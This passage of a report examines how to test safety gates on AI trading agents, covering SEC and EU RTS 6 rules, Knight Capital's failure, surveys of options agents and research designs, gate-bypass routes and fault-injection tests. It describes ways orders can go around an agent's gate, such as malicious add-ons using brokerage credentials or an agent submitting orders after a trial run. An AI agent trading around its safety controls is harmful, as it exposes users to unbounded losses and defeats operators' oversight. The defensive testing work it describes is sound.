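The rule also requires the broker to review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive to certify that the controls comply. It does not prescribe a testing method. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC's press release (2013) describes as the first enforcement action under the rule.

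### What the European rules add

The European Union gives more detailed instructions in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive 2014/65/EU* (2016), generally known as RTS 6. As adopted in 2016, it requires investment firms that use trading programs to do several things a replay does not cover:

- **Conformance tests.** Before deploying or materially updating a program, the firm checks that it works with the exchange's matching system and data feed.
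- **A separate test environment.** The firm tests for unintended behaviour and for problems in stressed markets on systems that are not trading.
- **Controlled deployment.** Before a program goes live, the firm limits the number of instruments and exchanges it can use, its positions, and the price, value and number of its orders.
- **Stress tests.** Once a year, the firm tests its systems and controls with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months.
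- **Records of changes.** The firm records what changed in the software, when, who changed it and who approved it.

A separate test environment protects the market from faulty tests, but it also means that a program can pass every test and still be missing from a live trading server, as Knight's was. Controlled deployment reduces the damage from such a mistake, provided its limits can block orders.

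The stress test covers growth in normal business better than it covers a runaway program. A firm whose busiest hour had 100,000 messages would test its controls with 200,000, but a fault like Knight's could produce millions. To learn whether its kill switch works in such a case, the firm has to test it at a much higher volume than the rule requires.

RTS 6 also requires a surveillance system that can replay the firm's own orders and trades. If the system uses complete records from the exchange, the replay will include orders that bypassed the gate. However, the system is meant to detect market manipulation, and its alerts can arrive as late as the next day.

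To catch faster problems, the firm must monitor its trading in real time and generate alerts within five seconds. At Knight's average pace, the unwanted positions would have grown in five seconds by about $12 million.

Firms may also let through an order that their controls have blocked, in exceptional cases and with approval from risk management. A replay that omits these exceptions tests stricter controls than the firm actually uses. Researchers could replay the firm's past approvals or report how often staff overrode the controls.

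### Retesting when the model changes

A language model can change while the trading program around it stays the same, for example when its vendor releases a new version. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (ESMA, February 2026) lists changes after which firms should consider testing again, including retraining a machine-learning component, replacing an outside provider or data feed, and changing a risk threshold or the logic of a kill switch. Small adjustments can also add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

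A new version of the underlying model would belong on this list. Replay results from the old version may no longer apply, because the new model could request larger positions or react differently when the gate cuts its orders. An operator should therefore record the exact model version with each test and keep using that version until a new one has passed.

According to the briefing, a firm also remains responsible for an algorithm it buys from someone else. If a program chooses the price, timing or size of an order, the trade counts as algorithmic even when a person approves the order before it goes out.

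The briefing is not binding, but it describes what European supervisors expect. It draws partly on a 2024 review that followed a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic countries. The review found that most firms had built controls into their trading, but that their practices differed and were not always robust. The law firm Macfarlanes notes that RTS 6 does not explicitly mention AI, but that ESMA expects firms to consider AI's influence in their annual self-assessments.

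### Safeguards in options agents

Of the 26 options-trading systems that Wang and Saxena scored in October 2026, 17 could trade without a person approving each order. Thirteen could reach an unbounded loss, including six of the eight connections that brokers offer to agents. Ten of the 22 systems that can place orders have a limit outside the model, but that count doesn't show what each limit measures.

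An option gives its buyer the right to buy or sell shares at a fixed price. The seller receives a payment and has to honour that right. Suppose an agent sells an option that obliges it to buy 100 shares at $100 each, and buys another that lets it sell them at $95. It receives a net payment of $1 per share. The most it can lose is

$$(100 - 95 - 1) \times 100 = \$400.$$

If the agent leaves out the protective second option and still receives $1 per share, its maximum loss rises to $9,900. If an agent sells someone the right to buy shares it doesn't own, its potential loss has no limit, because the share price can keep rising.

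A check that only counts contracts would give the same result for the protected and unprotected positions. Four of the 13 systems with unbounded losses enforced a cap on order size. Only four of the 22 systems that can place orders calculated the maximum loss and enforced a limit on it before trading.

The software that connects agents to the broker Webull contains limits on order value and quantity, but the functions that check option orders never apply them. This is the same kind of fault as Knight's unconnected position limit. A replay that tested those limits separately would not reveal the fault.

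Other safeguards are under the agent's own control. The broker tastytrade requires a trial run before an order, but the agent can request the trial and then submit the order itself within 60 seconds. The open-source Charles Schwab connector schwab-mcp asks a person for approval unless the operator disables this with a setting at startup. It also relies on the customer's account to restrict risky options, so the same code could expose one account to unlimited losses but not another.

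One small project, alpaca-options-agent, has a better design. It runs a fixed risk check first, and the model can then only decline trades that passed. It also sends all parts of a protected position as one order, so the risky part cannot fill without the part that protects it. The project had no stars on GitHub and traded on a practice account.

Wang and Saxena scored public documents and code at one point in time, so a running system may have more or fewer safeguards than they recorded. One person produced the scores with help from language models, and the study reports no measure of agreement between independent scorers. Wang and Saxena also found no public report of a loss caused by an autonomous options agent, and their counts describe what could happen without measuring how often it does.

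### Published designs and their released code

The safety layer described in an academic paper can also differ from the one in the code. In their September 2026 study, Wang and Saxena selected 15 trading-agent designs from 127 candidate papers. None of the 15 papers described a way to stop trading without waiting for a language model to reply.

TradingAgents, the most popular trading agent built from a chain of models, took more than four minutes per decision even in its fastest configuration. A replay with daily prices may hide this delay by treating the decision as immediate. If a stop depends on the same chain of models, the agent could keep trading for several minutes after the danger becomes visible.

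Seven of the designs had official code releases. None enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the language model, and none could send an order to a broker. A user who wants to trade has to write the broker connection and any code that checks orders before they are sent.

QuantAgent's paper describes a stop-loss and a separate risk-management agent, but the released code contains neither. FinMem has a more cautious mode that the released program never activates. Someone who replays either program on historical data is therefore testing a different system from the one in its paper.

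The study rated each design on nine measures of robustness and security, once from the paper and once from the code. For the seven designs with released code, the two ratings agreed in 39 of 63 cases. The code was rated higher in 21 cases and lower in three, all for QuantAgent. But 10 of the higher ratings were due to the code having no connection to a broker, and that protection disappears as soon as someone adds one.

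Claude Sonnet 5.5, a language model, audited the code three times, and all three runs gave the same result for 56 of the 63 ratings. The researchers checked the ratings that differed against the code. The finding that the code has no order connection is more certain than most of the ratings, because a separate automatic search also found none.

### When orders can go around the gate

In a replay, the agent can usually trade only through the gate, but a deployed agent may have other ways to trade. For example, if it can read the password or key for a brokerage account, a malicious add-on could use those credentials to send orders directly.

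Let $a$ be the share of harmful orders that the gate lets through, and $b$ the share that takes another route. The attack success rate for the whole system is

$$S = b + (1-b)\,a.$$

Suppose a replay finds that the gate lets through 5% of harmful orders. If one order in eight bypasses the gate in the deployed system, the overall share of harmful orders that get through is $0.125 + 0.875 \times 0.05 \approx 17\%$. An attacker who finds the bypass can use it for every order, which raises the rate to 100% however good the gate is.

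The replay measures $a$ and assumes $b$ is zero. To make that assumption true, the operator can give the trading key only to the gate and have the broker refuse orders from anywhere else. The operator can test this by turning off the gate and trying to place an order. If the order reaches the exchange, the agent has another route.

When a firm trades through another firm's direct connection to an exchange, the European rules in RTS 6 require all its orders to pass through controls set by the provider of that connection, separate from the firm's own. The provider's controls would catch an order that bypassed the firm's controls, as long as it broke one of the provider's limits.

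### Testing the system that will trade

After a replay, operators can test the deployed system in three further steps. Each step makes the test more realistic but also makes it harder to compare the system with an agent that has no gate.

| Test | Software | Fills | Account without the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline replay | Test copy | Simulated | Easy to add |
| Fault injection | Deployed version, connected to a test exchange | Simulated or artificial | Usually unnecessary |
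| Paper trading | Deployed version, except for the final connection | Simulated at live prices | Easy to add |
| Small live trial | Deployed version | Real | Requires more real money at risk |

Fault injection means deliberately breaking part of the system to see whether the safety layer still works. For a trading agent, testers could:

1. install an old version of the program on one server
2. hold back the messages that report completed trades
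3. freeze the price feed while the clock keeps running
4. stop the gate or cut its connection to the broker's records
5. push a test account over its position limit

In the last two cases, no new order that adds risk should reach the exchange. Holding back trade reports would have simulated part of Knight's failure, since its router kept trading after other software had recorded the customer orders as complete. These tests don't need a long price history because they have a clear correct outcome.

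Paper trading uses live prices but simulated money. The agent cannot already know how prices will move, and the operator can see delays, missing data and expired permissions that a replay may leave out. Wang and Saxena recommend sending attacks through the agent's own order path on a paper account before release, then publishing the worst possible loss from each resulting order.

A paper account depends on a simulator for its fills and may have different permissions from the live account. The operator should compare the two accounts' settings before trusting the test result. The test must also stay separate from real trading. In October 2011, Knight used artificial data for a weekend test, and one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using the data when the market opened on Monday, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then fixed that system but did not check more broadly whether its controls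 could stop wrong orders.

A small live trial is the first test of real fills and the real connection to the exchange. The limits in RTS 6's controlled deployment (few instruments, small positions and close monitoring) are suitable here. But a trial with small orders in a quiet month shows little about the market impact of large orders or about a crash. Operators therefore have to raise the limits gradually and retest the gate at each level.

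### Real fills without a second account

In October 2025, the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade crypto perpetual futures on Hyperliquid. Its public contest, Alpha Arena, avoided several weaknesses of replay because the orders had real fills, the models could not have memorised the prices, and the exchange could liquidate their positions.

The contest could not measure the effect of a gate, because no model had a second account that differed only in its safety layer. If one model lost less than another, the reason could have been its forecasts, its leverage or luck. The contest also started about a week after the October crash, so none of the accounts traded through it.

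An operator could fund two small accounts for the same model and put a gate on only one. Both would trade at nearly the same prices, as in a paired replay. But the ungated account would expose real money to the losses the gate is supposed to prevent. The model could also make different decisions in the two accounts by chance, so the operator would need many pairs or separate trading periods.

A cheaper option is to trade only with the gate and simulate the account without it, but then the simulator's errors affect only one of the two accounts. For example, if the simulator underestimates costs by 0.1% of the account, the account without the gate will look 0.1% better than it should.

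Operators can avoid this by simulating the account both with and without the gate, then checking the simulated account with the gate against the real one. If the two differ greatly, operators should correct the simulator before estimating how much the gate saved. The check covers only orders that the gate let through. The larger orders it stopped never reached the exchange, so their costs remain an estimate.
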